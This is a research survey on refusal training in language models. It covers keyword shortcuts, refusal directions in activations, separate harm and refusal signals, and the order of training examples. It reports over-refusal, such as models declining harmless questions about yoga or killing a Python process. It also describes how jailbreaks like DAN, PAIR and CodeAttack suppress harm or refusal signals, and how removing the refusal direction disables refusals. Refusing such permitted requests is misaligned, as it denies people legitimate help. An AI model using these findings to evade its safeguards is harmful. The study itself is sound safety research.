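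They first tested this idea by replacing the backgrounds in the bird pictures with plain grey. A network trained on data in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time got 73.8% right in its worst group, the combination of bird and background on which it did worst. On grey backgrounds, it got 93.7% right. When the background always matched in training, as in a stage with only blatant prompts, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4%, but accuracy on grey backgrounds was still 94%. The network had learned what the birds looked like even though its training data contained no exceptions to the match. It had already been trained on a large general image collection, so it resembles a language model entering refusal training more than a network starting from random weights would.

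Without such pretraining, a perfect correlation did more damage. Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures with a simple digit in the top half and something harder in the bottom half. When the digit always predicted the label, a new last layer could still classify the bottom half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the digit failed to predict the label in just 1% of the training pictures, the new layer did nearly as well as possible even on cars and trucks. This is another reason to include a few hard examples in the easy stage, since even rare exceptions may preserve a feature that the network doesn't yet use.

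### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the shortcut to find the examples that contradict it. They train a network briefly, so that it learns the easy patterns, and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. A second network then trains on all the data with extra weight on those errors:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(x,y;\theta) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(x,y;\theta)$$

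Here $\ell$ is the loss on an example with input $x$ and label $y$, and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ is the extra weight. The method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points across four datasets. That closed 75% of the gap between standard training and a method that uses the group label of every training example.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the two repairs on the same datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

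| Dataset | Misleading cue | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 86.7% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Gender, for hair color | 46.9% | 81.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Words like "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% | 69.3% | 70.1% |

The two language datasets are the most relevant because their shortcuts are words. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and it learns to treat "never" as a sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments and learns to associate mentions of a religion or ethnic group with toxicity. Both repairs helped on these datasets, but less than on the image datasets.

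Both methods require knowing the shortcut in advance. Last-layer retraining needs examples sorted by group. Just Train Twice needs a smaller sorted set for choosing its settings. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA dropped from 81.1% to 40.6%. Exceptions were also poorly isolated in its error set on MultiNLI, where the worst group made up 2.2% of the errors and 1.0% of the data. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up 19.1% of the errors and 1.2% of the data.

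Only last-layer retraining bears on whether a shortcut survives later training. Just Train Twice trains a new network the second time, so its success shows that giving more weight to hard examples works, but not that a network can unlearn a shortcut it already has.

### What the repairs reveal about persistence

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested why the repair works. They varied how common the exceptions were in the original training data and, separately, in the data for the new last layer. Retraining helped only if the new data was better balanced than the old, and did harm if it was worse balanced. After retraining at a given balance, a network's worst-group accuracy was very similar to that of a network trained at that balance from the start, especially on CivilComments. In this setting, the balance of the latest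 data mattered far more than what the network had seen first.

This strongly supports the view that content matters more than order. However, the method discards the old last layer and learns the shortcut's weight from scratch, while later refusal training has to change the existing weights. With frozen features, fitting the last layer is a convex problem, so the starting weights should matter only if training stops too early or the learning rate is too low.

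The shortcut feature seems to survive later training. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks develop separate groups of units for spurious and core features, and that they retain the spurious ones even after fully learning the core ones. A model that has stopped refusing by keyword may therefore still have the keyword feature, and a later batch of blatantly harmful prompts could cause it to refuse by keyword again.

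Networks also sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting a new classifier to features from all the layers. A language model that hard examples fail to correct may therefore still represent intent in its earlier layers, even if its last layers don't.

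It is less clear that the repairs work for current language models. Hill and colleagues' language experiments used BERT-Base, a 2018 model that is tiny by today's standards. A chat model also uses its last layer to choose the next token for every task, rather than to sort prompts into "refuse" and "answer", so replacing that layer would destroy much more than the refusal rule.

Studies of newer models test the broader idea that a little well-chosen data can weaken a shortcut. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) trained models with about 3 billion parameters on formal reasoning problems. Their method splits each prediction into two steps to keep misleading associations from pretraining out of the answer. With 100 training examples, these models did better than models trained with ordinary SFT and some larger models, including on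 unfamiliar kinds of problems. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), fine-tuning vision-language models on varied examples of misleading cues helped them handle cues they had not seen before, but a larger share of such examples lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Both results suggest that current models can give up shortcuts they learned earlier, but neither involves refusal. The training method may also matter. Shuieh and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and a related preference method, and found that none of the three handled spurious correlations best across all tasks.

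### How much of this applies to refusal training

Refusal training usually involves a large model and a few thousand prompts, so it should be one of the cases where early data does little lasting harm. Harwani and Zheng's largest language model had about 0.7 parameters for each byte of text it processed. If each of Kumar and colleagues' 10,931 pairs takes up 2,000 bytes, a model with 8 billion parameters that makes five passes through them would have more than 70 parameters per byte, about 100 times as many.

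This comparison is rough, and it changes if developers use LoRA. If the added matrices contained 40 million parameters, there would be about 0.4 parameters per byte, fewer than in Harwani and Zheng's model. But LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, and learning when to refuse should take much less capacity than learning to predict a new language.

The kind of early data also matters. Random labels share no rule with correct ones, so a network has to memorize them and gains little it can use later. Blatant prompts are correctly labeled, and a model that judges intent gets both the blatant and the subtle ones right. The early stage therefore teaches an incomplete rule, and the only thing the model must unlearn to get the hard examples right is its overreliance on certain words.

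The timing of refusal training is also evidence against a critical period. By the time it starts, the model has trained on a huge amount of text, and any phase when it was especially easy to change is probably over. The blatant and subtle prompts both come late in training, a short time apart.

On this evidence, the habit of refusing by keyword is unlikely to survive SFT if later examples contradict it often enough and the learning rate is still high when the model trains on them. The best support comes from Son and colleagues' results for Llama and Qwen, where later training removed a strong habit of over-refusal. The underlying feature probably survives, which matters mainly if further training makes the model rely on it again. Heavy repetition of a small set of blatantly harmful requests could plausibly reduce the model's ability to learn, but nobody has shown this at the amounts normally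 used in refusal training.

Reinforcement learning is riskier because the model learns from its own answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that if a model overfits early, it will write poorer answers, which then become its training data. GRPO also gets no training signal from hard prompts that the model always gets wrong.

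## What the internal refusal signal responds to

Refusal rates can't show whether a model still has a keyword rule it no longer acts on, or whether it detected the harm in a request it answered. Researchers therefore also study activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model reads a prompt. In many chat models, one pattern in these numbers controls refusal. This section covers whether that pattern is produced by the words in a prompt or the intent behind it.

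### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p\in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B} x(p)$$

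Here $H$ and $B$ are the harmful and harmless instructions, and $x(p)$ is the activation at one layer and one token position. The positions all come after the instruction, where the chat template marks the end of the user's turn. A prompt's projection on the direction is

$$s(p) = \frac{r\cdot x(p)}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

A high value means that, along this one line, the prompt looks like the average harmful instruction.

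Each layer and position gives a different direction $r$. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal while barely changing the model's responses to harmless prompts. Removing this direction from the models' activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

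These results show how the signal affects refusal, but not what in the prompt produces it. Similarly, raising the score $z$ in the two-weight model causes a refusal whether the model has a strong keyword weight or a strong intent weight. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of the direction is unclear, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### Several directions, one control

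Later work found more than one such direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimizing their effect on refusal instead of subtracting averages. They found whole cones of them. A cone consists of every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. Every direction in the cone controls refusal.

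Perpendicular directions can still interact, because later layers may mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test of independence, in which intervening on one direction must leave the other unaffected across the layers, and several refusal directions passed. A model could in principle have one refusal mechanism that responds to words and another that responds to intent. But the experiment doesn't show which prompts activate each direction, because the researchers selected directions for their effect on the response.

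In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech, unqualified professional advice, or requests too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for hate speech and help with crime were very similar (cosine 0.92), while the main safety direction had little in common with the one for incomplete requests (0.13). Typical cosines were between 0.4 and 0.6.

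The middle values are hard to interpret because 10 of the 11 directions subtract the same harmless average. If two harmful averages $a$ and $b$ and the harmless average $c$ all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, the cosine between $a-c$ and $b-c$ is 0.5, even though the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is 0. Some of the similarity between kinds of refusal may therefore come from the harmless average that their directions share.

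Despite their differences, the 11 directions had almost the same effect on behavior. The researchers tested them on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model was right on half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Strengthening any of the directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, so accuracy stayed at about 50%. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a statement that the request was unclear.

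So none of these directions makes the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They seem to act after the model has processed the request, when it commits to a response. Joad and colleagues measured the signal just before the response begins and note that earlier positions might contain more information about the request.

### Where over-refused prompts lie

If an alarming word triggers the same internal signal as a harmful request, harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses should produce activations similar to those for harmful prompts. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with harmless tasks applied to sensitive text, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence about killing someone. They computed one direction for refused harmful prompts and another for refused harmless prompts, in each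 case by taking the average activation and subtracting the average for harmless prompts the model answered.

The two directions overlapped only partly, with a cosine of 0.41 at layer 17. The direction for refusing harmful requests was much the same across tasks. But the wrongly refused prompts lay among the answered prompts for the same task, and the shift from answered to wrongly refused prompts was small and varied in direction from task to task. Removing the harmful-refusal direction therefore reduced correct refusals more than it reduced over-refusal.

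This counts against the idea that one keyword signal causes both kinds of refusal. It is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the activations mostly reflect the task. A simple classifier could identify the task with 80% accuracy from the first layer and 99% by layer 6. Two translation requests may lie close together because both ask for a translation, even if the model refuses one of them because it contains an alarming word. The word could still cause a small shift within the cluster.

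A classifier could tell refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones almost perfectly from layer 1, before the model has done much processing. Maskey and colleagues warn that the classifier may have picked up differences in wording and in the source datasets.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, offer the clearest evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are different steps. They first found that when they removed the chat-template tokens that follow the user's instruction, models often stopped refusing the same harmful prompts. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens, after the model has read the whole request.

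They therefore compared two positions: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the entire input, including the template. At each position, they worked out where two groups of correctly handled prompts lie, namely harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Then they looked at the model's mistakes:

| Prompt | Nearer group at the end of the instruction | Nearer group at the end of the template |
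|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Refused harmful prompts | Answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless, but refused | Answered harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts |

At the end of the instruction, the model's representations of prompts group by whether the prompts are harmful. A few tokens later, they group by whether the model is about to refuse. A model that refuses the question about killing a Python process may therefore have first represented it as harmless.

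Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. Adding either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. In Llama 2, the two directions were close to perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

To separate the effects of the harm and refusal directions, the researchers used a task in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to different words. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, the model normally answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harm direction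 or adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No".

These results are good evidence that the harm direction changes the model's answer about the request, while the refusal direction pushes it toward words that sound like a refusal. The experiment doesn't rule out that the refusal direction also affects the model's judgment. "No" itself sounds like a refusal, so the push toward it could hide a small increase in perceived harm.

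Because recognizing harm and refusing are separate, a keyword rule could affect either one. A model could learn that the word "kill" means harm, or it could recognize harm correctly but still learn to refuse whenever the word appears. The wrongly refused prompts in Zhao and colleagues' experiment fit the second description better, because the harm signal correctly classified them as harmless.

### Which disguised requests still register as harmful

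The same approach can show why a model answers a disguised harmful request. If the refusal signal falls while the harm signal stays high, the model recognized the harm but still didn't refuse. If both signals fall, the model didn't recognize the harm.

Zhao and colleagues found that disguising harmful requests lowered the refusal signal overall, while the harm signal stayed strong for some kinds of disguise. They used the harm signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activation at the end of the instruction is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. Latent Guard identified 75% of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2's refusals through persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. So for about three quarters of these requests, Qwen2 failed to refuse even though its activations resembled those for harmful requests.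 Latent Guard also did well on harmless prompts that models had wrongly refused, so it was not labeling everything as harmful.

Other disguises do weaken recognition. *HARC* and an earlier study of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusal) complicate Zhao and colleagues' account. *HARC* (2026) compared three kinds of disguise and measured both signals while the model read the prompt:

| Disguise | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Where the failure seems to be |
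|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play template (DAN) | Intact | Suppressed | Between recognition and refusal |
| Automatic rewording (PAIR) | Reversed | Active | Recognition |
| Request placed in computer code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Recognition |

With PAIR jailbreak prompts, the harm signal pointed toward harmless. We would expect this if the model recognized harm partly by wording, though a change of context could have the same effect. The refusal signal is harder to explain, because it was active even though the model answered. A single reading of that signal therefore doesn't always predict the response.

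PAIR was also the attack against which Kumar and colleagues' easy-first method helped LLaMA-3-8B least. If rewording keeps the model from recognizing the harm, training that only strengthens the link from recognition to refusal would not help much. This explanation is speculative, because neither study measured both effects in the same model.

Once the model began responding, both signals became strong again for DAN and PAIR, though not for CodeAttack. The model can apparently detect harm in its own answer after missing it in the request. *HARC* concludes that the signals return too late to change the course of the response.

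*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also found that the most effective jailbreaks greatly reduce how harmful a prompt appears to the model, though the reduction varies by jailbreak type. Together, these studies suggest that persuasion and role-play mostly keep the model from refusing requests it still recognizes as harmful, while rewording and code also make the harm harder for it to recognize.

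None of them tested the simplest case, a direct harmful request in plain words, such as the one about the relative and her house. The disguises all add something to the request or change its form. If the harm signal were high for plain requests that a model answers, the model would already recognize the harm and would only need to learn to act on it. A low signal would mean that the model had not yet learned what makes such requests harmful.

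### The vocabulary confound

All of these readings depend on how researchers compute the directions. If the harmful prompts are full of alarming words and the harmless ones are not, the difference between their average activations reflects vocabulary as well as harm. The table shows which prompts each study used.

| Study | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Do the two sides share alarming words? |
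|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023, HarmBench | Alpaca | Rarely |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | SALAD-Bench | Alpaca | Rarely |
| Joad and colleagues, main safety direction | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | Not by design |
| Joad and colleagues, XSTest direction | XSTest | XSTest | Yes |
| Maskey and colleagues | Mainly JailbreakBench | Tasks with text from Alpaca and XSTest | Partly |

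Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench and HarmBench repeat overt phrases about crime. Alpaca consists of everyday instructions. A direction computed from these datasets could therefore separate harmful from harmless requests by their wording, even if the model did not represent their purpose.

A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Take $k$ and $s$, the two-weight model's ±1 markers for an alarming word and for harm. Suppose that a model represents both perfectly, along perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1, with the word twice as strong:

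$$x = 2k\,u + s\,v$$

In the imaginary dataset of 1,000 prompts, the average of $k$ is 0.9 for the harmful prompts and −0.9 for the harmless ones. Subtracting the averages gives

$$r = 3.6\,u + 2\,v$$

Most of this direction is vocabulary. Contrast pairs have the same $k$ on both sides, so the word cancels and leaves $r = 2v$. The projections of the four example prompts are very different in the two cases:

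| Prompt | Direction from blatant and everyday prompts | Direction from contrast pairs |
|---|---|---|
| How to kill a person | 2.23 | 1 |
| How to kill a Python process | 1.26 | −1 |
| How to get a confused relative to sign away her house | −1.26 | 1 |
| How to bake bread | −2.23 | −1 |

The first direction ranks the Python question as more harmful than the question about the relative, although the model represents the intent of both correctly. A researcher relying on that direction would wrongly conclude that the model can't distinguish the two questions.

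Arditi and colleagues chose their direction by its effect on refusal, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a direction that partly represents vocabulary and partly represents refusal can still control refusal. There is also some evidence that directions computed by subtracting averages include more than refusal. Removing Arditi and colleagues' direction lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and Wollschläger and colleagues' optimized directions reduced that loss by an average of 40%.

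The problem shows up in real networks. Maruyama and Pace followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. They computed directions for seven kinds of harm, using harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca. Even at the start, when the network had learned nothing, the directions separated new prompts from the same two sources very well, because differences in the words alone were enough to tell them apart.

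They then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. For some kinds of harm, the AUROC at early checkpoints dropped from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but for violence and privacy it stayed near the maximum. The most informative test paired harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with harmless versions that kept the same structure. On these pairs, the untrained network was near chance, and the separation improved during training. When the harmless versions also differed in phrasing and sentence structure, the suspiciously high early scores returned. A good contrast pair therefore has to match the form of the request as well as its vocabulary.

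Joad and colleagues' XSTest direction gives a rough idea of how much of the usual refusal direction remains after this kind of matching. If they computed it like the other directions, from refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, both sets of prompts contain alarming words. Its cosine with the main safety direction was 0.63, even though the two were computed from different sets of harmless prompts. This suggests that the usual direction reflects more than vocabulary, but a substantial part of it differs from the XSTest direction. Some of that difference is probably noise, since each set had only 32 prompts.

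The prompts in each XSTest pair differ by a few words, so the refusal direction could encode those words instead of intent. Using many pairs on different topics would average out the word differences.

The confound affects Zhao and colleagues' work less than the others'. Wrongly refused prompts that contained alarming words looked harmless in the signal at the end of the instruction, whereas they should have looked harmful if the signal tracked only such words. The result for harmful prompts that the models answered is less convincing, because those prompts may have shared vocabulary with the harmful prompts that the models refused.

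### The signal before and during refusal training

Models seem to acquire at least part of the signal before refusal training. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and measured it in the corresponding base model. Harmful prompts had high similarity to the direction and harmless prompts had low similarity, much as in the chat models. They concluded that refusal training uses an existing representation instead of building a new one.

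This seems to conflict with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that OLMo-3's refusal direction mostly forms after pretraining and has a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest equivalent in the base model. Both findings could be true, because if two groups of prompts lie 20 standard deviations apart, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the line between them still separates them by about three standard deviations. The vocabulary confound could also explain part of Arditi and colleagues' result, since a base model certainly represents the difference between AdvBench's words and Alpaca's.

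Maruyama and Pace found that the relationships among the seven kinds of harm changed most early in pretraining and then stayed fairly stable. The largest single change in the harm directions came between the base model and the SFT version, and it persisted through DPO and into the final model. They don't know how many training steps separate those two checkpoints, so the change may have been gradual.

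They also added directions from earlier checkpoints to the finished chat model, which had refused about 31% of a mix of harmful and harmless questions. The earliest directions produced gibberish or had no reliable effect. Directions from about step 100,000 onward changed refusal predictably, and those from after SFT had a much stronger effect. Pushing toward harm could make the model refuse nearly everything, while pushing away from it lowered refusal only modestly. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that harm is one input to refusal but doesn't fully determine it.

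On this view, refusal training mostly teaches a model to connect signals it already has to refusal. Training on blatant prompts alone can connect the word signal, the harm signal or both, because nearly every harmful prompt at that stage triggers both. Later, subtle prompts would then have to strengthen the connection between the harm signal and refusal. That should be fairly easy if the harm signal responds to harm described in plain words, and much harder if it doesn't.

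Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, which reversed the models' refusals but had little effect on the harm signal, much as in the study of models that take spoken input. If the keyword rule lies in the link between the harm signal and refusal, later examples can therefore change it. But if recognition of harm itself depends on keywords, a later stage of hard refusal examples might leave that fault largely in place.

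### A measurement that would bear on order

None of these studies compared models trained on the same refusal data in different orders, so they can't show that easy-first training produced any feature of the signal. Even Maruyama and Pace's checkpoints all come from one training history.

The internal signal could still provide a more sensitive test than refusal rates. Let $W_s$ and $H_s$ be the word and intent effects from the clean test, computed from average projections instead of refusal rates. When both are positive, the share due to words is $W_s/(W_s+H_s)$. After training on blatant prompts alone, the two-weight model's refusal rates have a word effect of 0.95 and an intent effect of 0.04, so it seems to ignore intent almost completely. Measured on its score $z$, the effects are 8 and 2, so the share due to words is 80%, and the model has learned more about intent than its refusal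 rates show.

To test for entrenchment, researchers could add this measurement to a controlled comparison of easy-first and shuffled training, run with several random seeds. They would save checkpoints before refusal training, at the end of the blatant stage, and at regular points after the hard examples are introduced. At each checkpoint, they would measure the share of the refusal signal due to words at both of Zhao and colleagues' positions. A rise during the blatant stage would show that the model learned the keyword rule first. They could conclude that the order entrenched the rule only if the share ended higher in the easy-first runs than in the shuffled runs.

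If the share were higher at the end of the template but not at the end of the instruction, it would mean that easy-first training had affected how the model turns recognition into refusal. A higher share at both positions would suggest that the training had affected recognition as well.

The refusal direction can move during training. If researchers computed it only from the finished model, they might miss a signal that an early checkpoint represents along a different direction. If they recomputed it at each checkpoint from blatant and everyday prompts, differences in vocabulary would affect every measurement. They would do better to recompute it from contrast pairs at each checkpoint, check that it still controls refusal there, and measure the signal on a separate set of the four kinds of prompt. Since refusal can depend on several directions, they should also confirm that any difference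 in the signal appears in the refusal rates.

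## What happens when hard or contrasting examples come first

If training on easy examples first makes a model rely more on keywords, training in a different order should make it rely on them less. Researchers have tried starting with the hardest harmful prompts, alternating harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes, and teaching a model to tell the two apart before it learns to refuse. Each approach affects how a model refuses, but none varies only the order of training, so they test the claim about order less directly than they seem to.

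### Starting with the hardest prompts

Gupta and colleagues took harmful prompts disguised as role-play or hypothetical scenarios and ranked them by how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered them harmfully. They trained only on the 2,388 prompts that the model answered harmfully sometimes but not always, because each of these also had a safe answer to imitate. They picked that answer at random from the model's own safe answers to the prompt and used the same one in every run.

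They built five training sets:

- Hard: the 2,388 prompts, from hardest to easiest
- Random: the same prompts in random order
- Control: the same number of ordinary harmless prompts
- Hard-Mixed: the Hard sequence, alternating with harmless prompts in the same disguised style
- Random-Mixed: the Random sequence, alternating with the same harmless prompts

The training program read each set from top to bottom without shuffling, so the models were trained on the prompts in these orders. The table gives the results halfway through training. Each of the two middle columns covers a different collection of harmless prompts that look like attempts to get past refusal.

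| Training set | Attack success rate (WildJailbreak) | Refused disguised harmless (WildJailbreak) | Refused disguised harmless (WildGuardMix) | Refused plain harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
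| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training on the Hard set made the model much safer, but it then refused more than 80% of disguised harmless prompts. So hard examples can also teach a surface shortcut, based on a request's style instead of its alarming words. The Random set had nearly the same effect, which suggests that the shortcut comes from disguised prompts in general, not from seeing the hardest ones first.

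The Hard and Random sets contain no harmless prompts, so nothing in them discourages broad refusal. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five Arabic-capable chat models on refusals alone. Three were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts by step 10, and the other two by step 30. Gupta and colleagues' model, by contrast, still answered about two thirds of plain harmless prompts, so its refusals depended at least partly on style.

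Gupta and colleagues report results only from halfway through the full pass, because they considered most of the remaining prompts too easy to be useful. At that point, the models trained on the Hard and Random sets had seen different prompts, so any difference between them could come from the choice of prompts, their order, or both. If both models had finished the pass, they would have trained on the same prompts, and any difference would have come from order.

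Even the finished runs would have been a lopsided test. The learning rate followed a cosine curve down to zero, so ignoring a short warm-up, the share of the total learning that happens in the first half is

$$\frac{\int_0^{1/2}(1+\cos \pi t)\,dt}{\int_0^{1}(1+\cos \pi t)\,dt} = \frac12+\frac1\pi \approx 82\%$$

The easy prompts at the end of the Hard sequence would have had little influence. Meta had also already safety-trained the model, so the hard prompts came first only in the additional training.

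### Alternating with harmless look-alikes

In the mixed sets, a harmless look-alike followed every harmful prompt. Each update used five prompts of each kind, so style alone never predicted the right response during training. This is a more extreme version of introducing later data early. The mixed sets cut refusals of disguised harmless prompts to about 50% with the hardest prompts and to 30–40% with a random selection, while the attack success rate rose by 3 to 5 percentage points.

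The pattern was similar for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the Hard set raised its refusal rate on disguised harmless prompts from 14–22% to 90–94%. Mixing brought the rate down to 66–73% with the hardest prompts and to 52–55% with a random selection.

It is hard to tell from these rates whether a model has become better at judging requests or just more or less cautious. A standard measure from signal detection theory helps separate the two:

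$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of harmful prompts handled safely}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of harmless prompts refused})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If a model only becomes more cautious, both shares rise and $d'$ stays the same. Applied to the two WildJailbreak columns, and to the matching figures for the smaller model, it gives:

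| Training set | $d'$, 8 billion parameters | $d'$, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| Hard | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Random | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Hard-Mixed | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Random-Mixed | 1.94 | 1.43 |

Measured by $d'$, no training set made either model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in the same style. The sets without harmless prompts made both models much worse at this, and mixing in harmless prompts recovered some or nearly all of the loss. Training on the hardest prompts clearly changed $d'$ only in the larger model's mixed runs, where it gave a lower value than training on a random selection. In the other runs, the hardest prompts mostly changed how cautious the model was, or had little effect. The measure is rough because a safe response to a harmful prompt isn't always a refusal, and because it assumes two bell curves of equal width.

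Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half did better on harmless prompts because it included easier harmful ones, which taught the model finer distinctions. The hardest prompts may also most resemble harmless requests, so learning to refuse them could lead the model to refuse more harmless requests too. Neither explanation has been tested. No run put the harmless prompts in a separate block, so the benefit of mixing could come entirely from having these prompts in the data, not from alternating them with harmful ones.

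### Why refusals spread to look-alikes

The similarity measure $K$, which Lu and colleagues use in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* to explain over-refusal, has a simple form for a model with a single refusal score $z$:

$$K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta z(x)$$

where $\nabla_\theta z(x)$ lists how much the score for prompt $x$ would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the same parameters push both scores up, $K$ is positive, and teaching the model to refuse $x$ also makes it more likely to refuse $x'$.

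In the two-weight model, where $z = 2ak+bs$, this works out to $K = 4k'k+s's$. The table gives $K$ between the question about killing a person and each of the other three prompts, divided by that question's $K$ with itself. The last column uses a keyword feature strength of 0.5 instead of 2.

| Other prompt | Keyword strength 2 | Keyword strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How to kill a Python process | 0.6 | −0.6 |
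| How to get a confused relative to sign away her house | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| How to bake bread | −1 | −1 |

With the strong keyword feature, every step that raises the refusal score for killing a person also raises the score for the Python question by 60% as much, and lowers the score for the question about the relative by the same amount. With the weak feature, both effects reverse. Refusal training adjusts only $a$ and $b$, which don't appear in $K$, so in this model no amount of refusal training can change how refusals spread unless the features change first.

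A language model's features can change during refusal training, but ordinary SFT barely affected $K$ in Lu and colleagues' measurements. For a language model, $K$ is a table of numbers because the model scores every possible first token. The researchers approximated part of this table, using the most likely tokens and a subset of the parameters, and reported its overall size. This size ignores signs, so a large value means that two prompts strongly affect each other, but not that the effect is toward refusal. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from XSTest, where they share much of their wording by design.

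The early rise in refusals of the hurricane question fits this account, but the evidence is narrow. The figure of about 10% comes from one prompt and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two larger models showed only minor fluctuations on the same prompt. The figure is also a sum over a list of stock phrases, some of which are the beginnings of others, so it may count some refusals twice. A check on 300 ordinary prompts did show a sharp rise, again in the smallest model.

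ALLaM, one of Zbib and colleagues' Arabic-capable models, refused broadly at first and became more selective later. It refused 39.9% of harmless prompts at step 50 and 19.5% at step 200, while still refusing more than 92% of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B did not improve this way and still refused about 37% of harmless prompts at the end.

### Learning the difference before learning to refuse

If $K$ is already high before refusal training, one remedy is to lower it first. Lu and colleagues added a short contrastive stage with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. This stage trains the model's activations at a middle layer and doesn't teach the model to answer or refuse anything. The loss pushes the activations of a harmful and a harmless prompt apart if their cosine similarity is above 0.25, and pulls those of two prompts of the same kind together if it is below 0.75. Only the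 layers up to that middle layer change, and the stage takes less than a minute.

Ordinary refusal training follows. The table compares this sequence with refusal training alone and with refusal training that includes the same 250 harmless prompts. The share of harmless prompts answered is an average over four benchmarks not in the training data.

| Model | Measure | Refusal training alone | Harmless prompts added to refusal training | Contrastive stage first |
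|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Harmless prompts answered | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| | Safe responses to harmful prompts | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless prompts answered | 72% | 78% | 88% |
| | Safe responses to harmful prompts | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless prompts answered | 82% | 82% | 92% |
| | Safe responses to harmful prompts | 93% | 91% | 91% |

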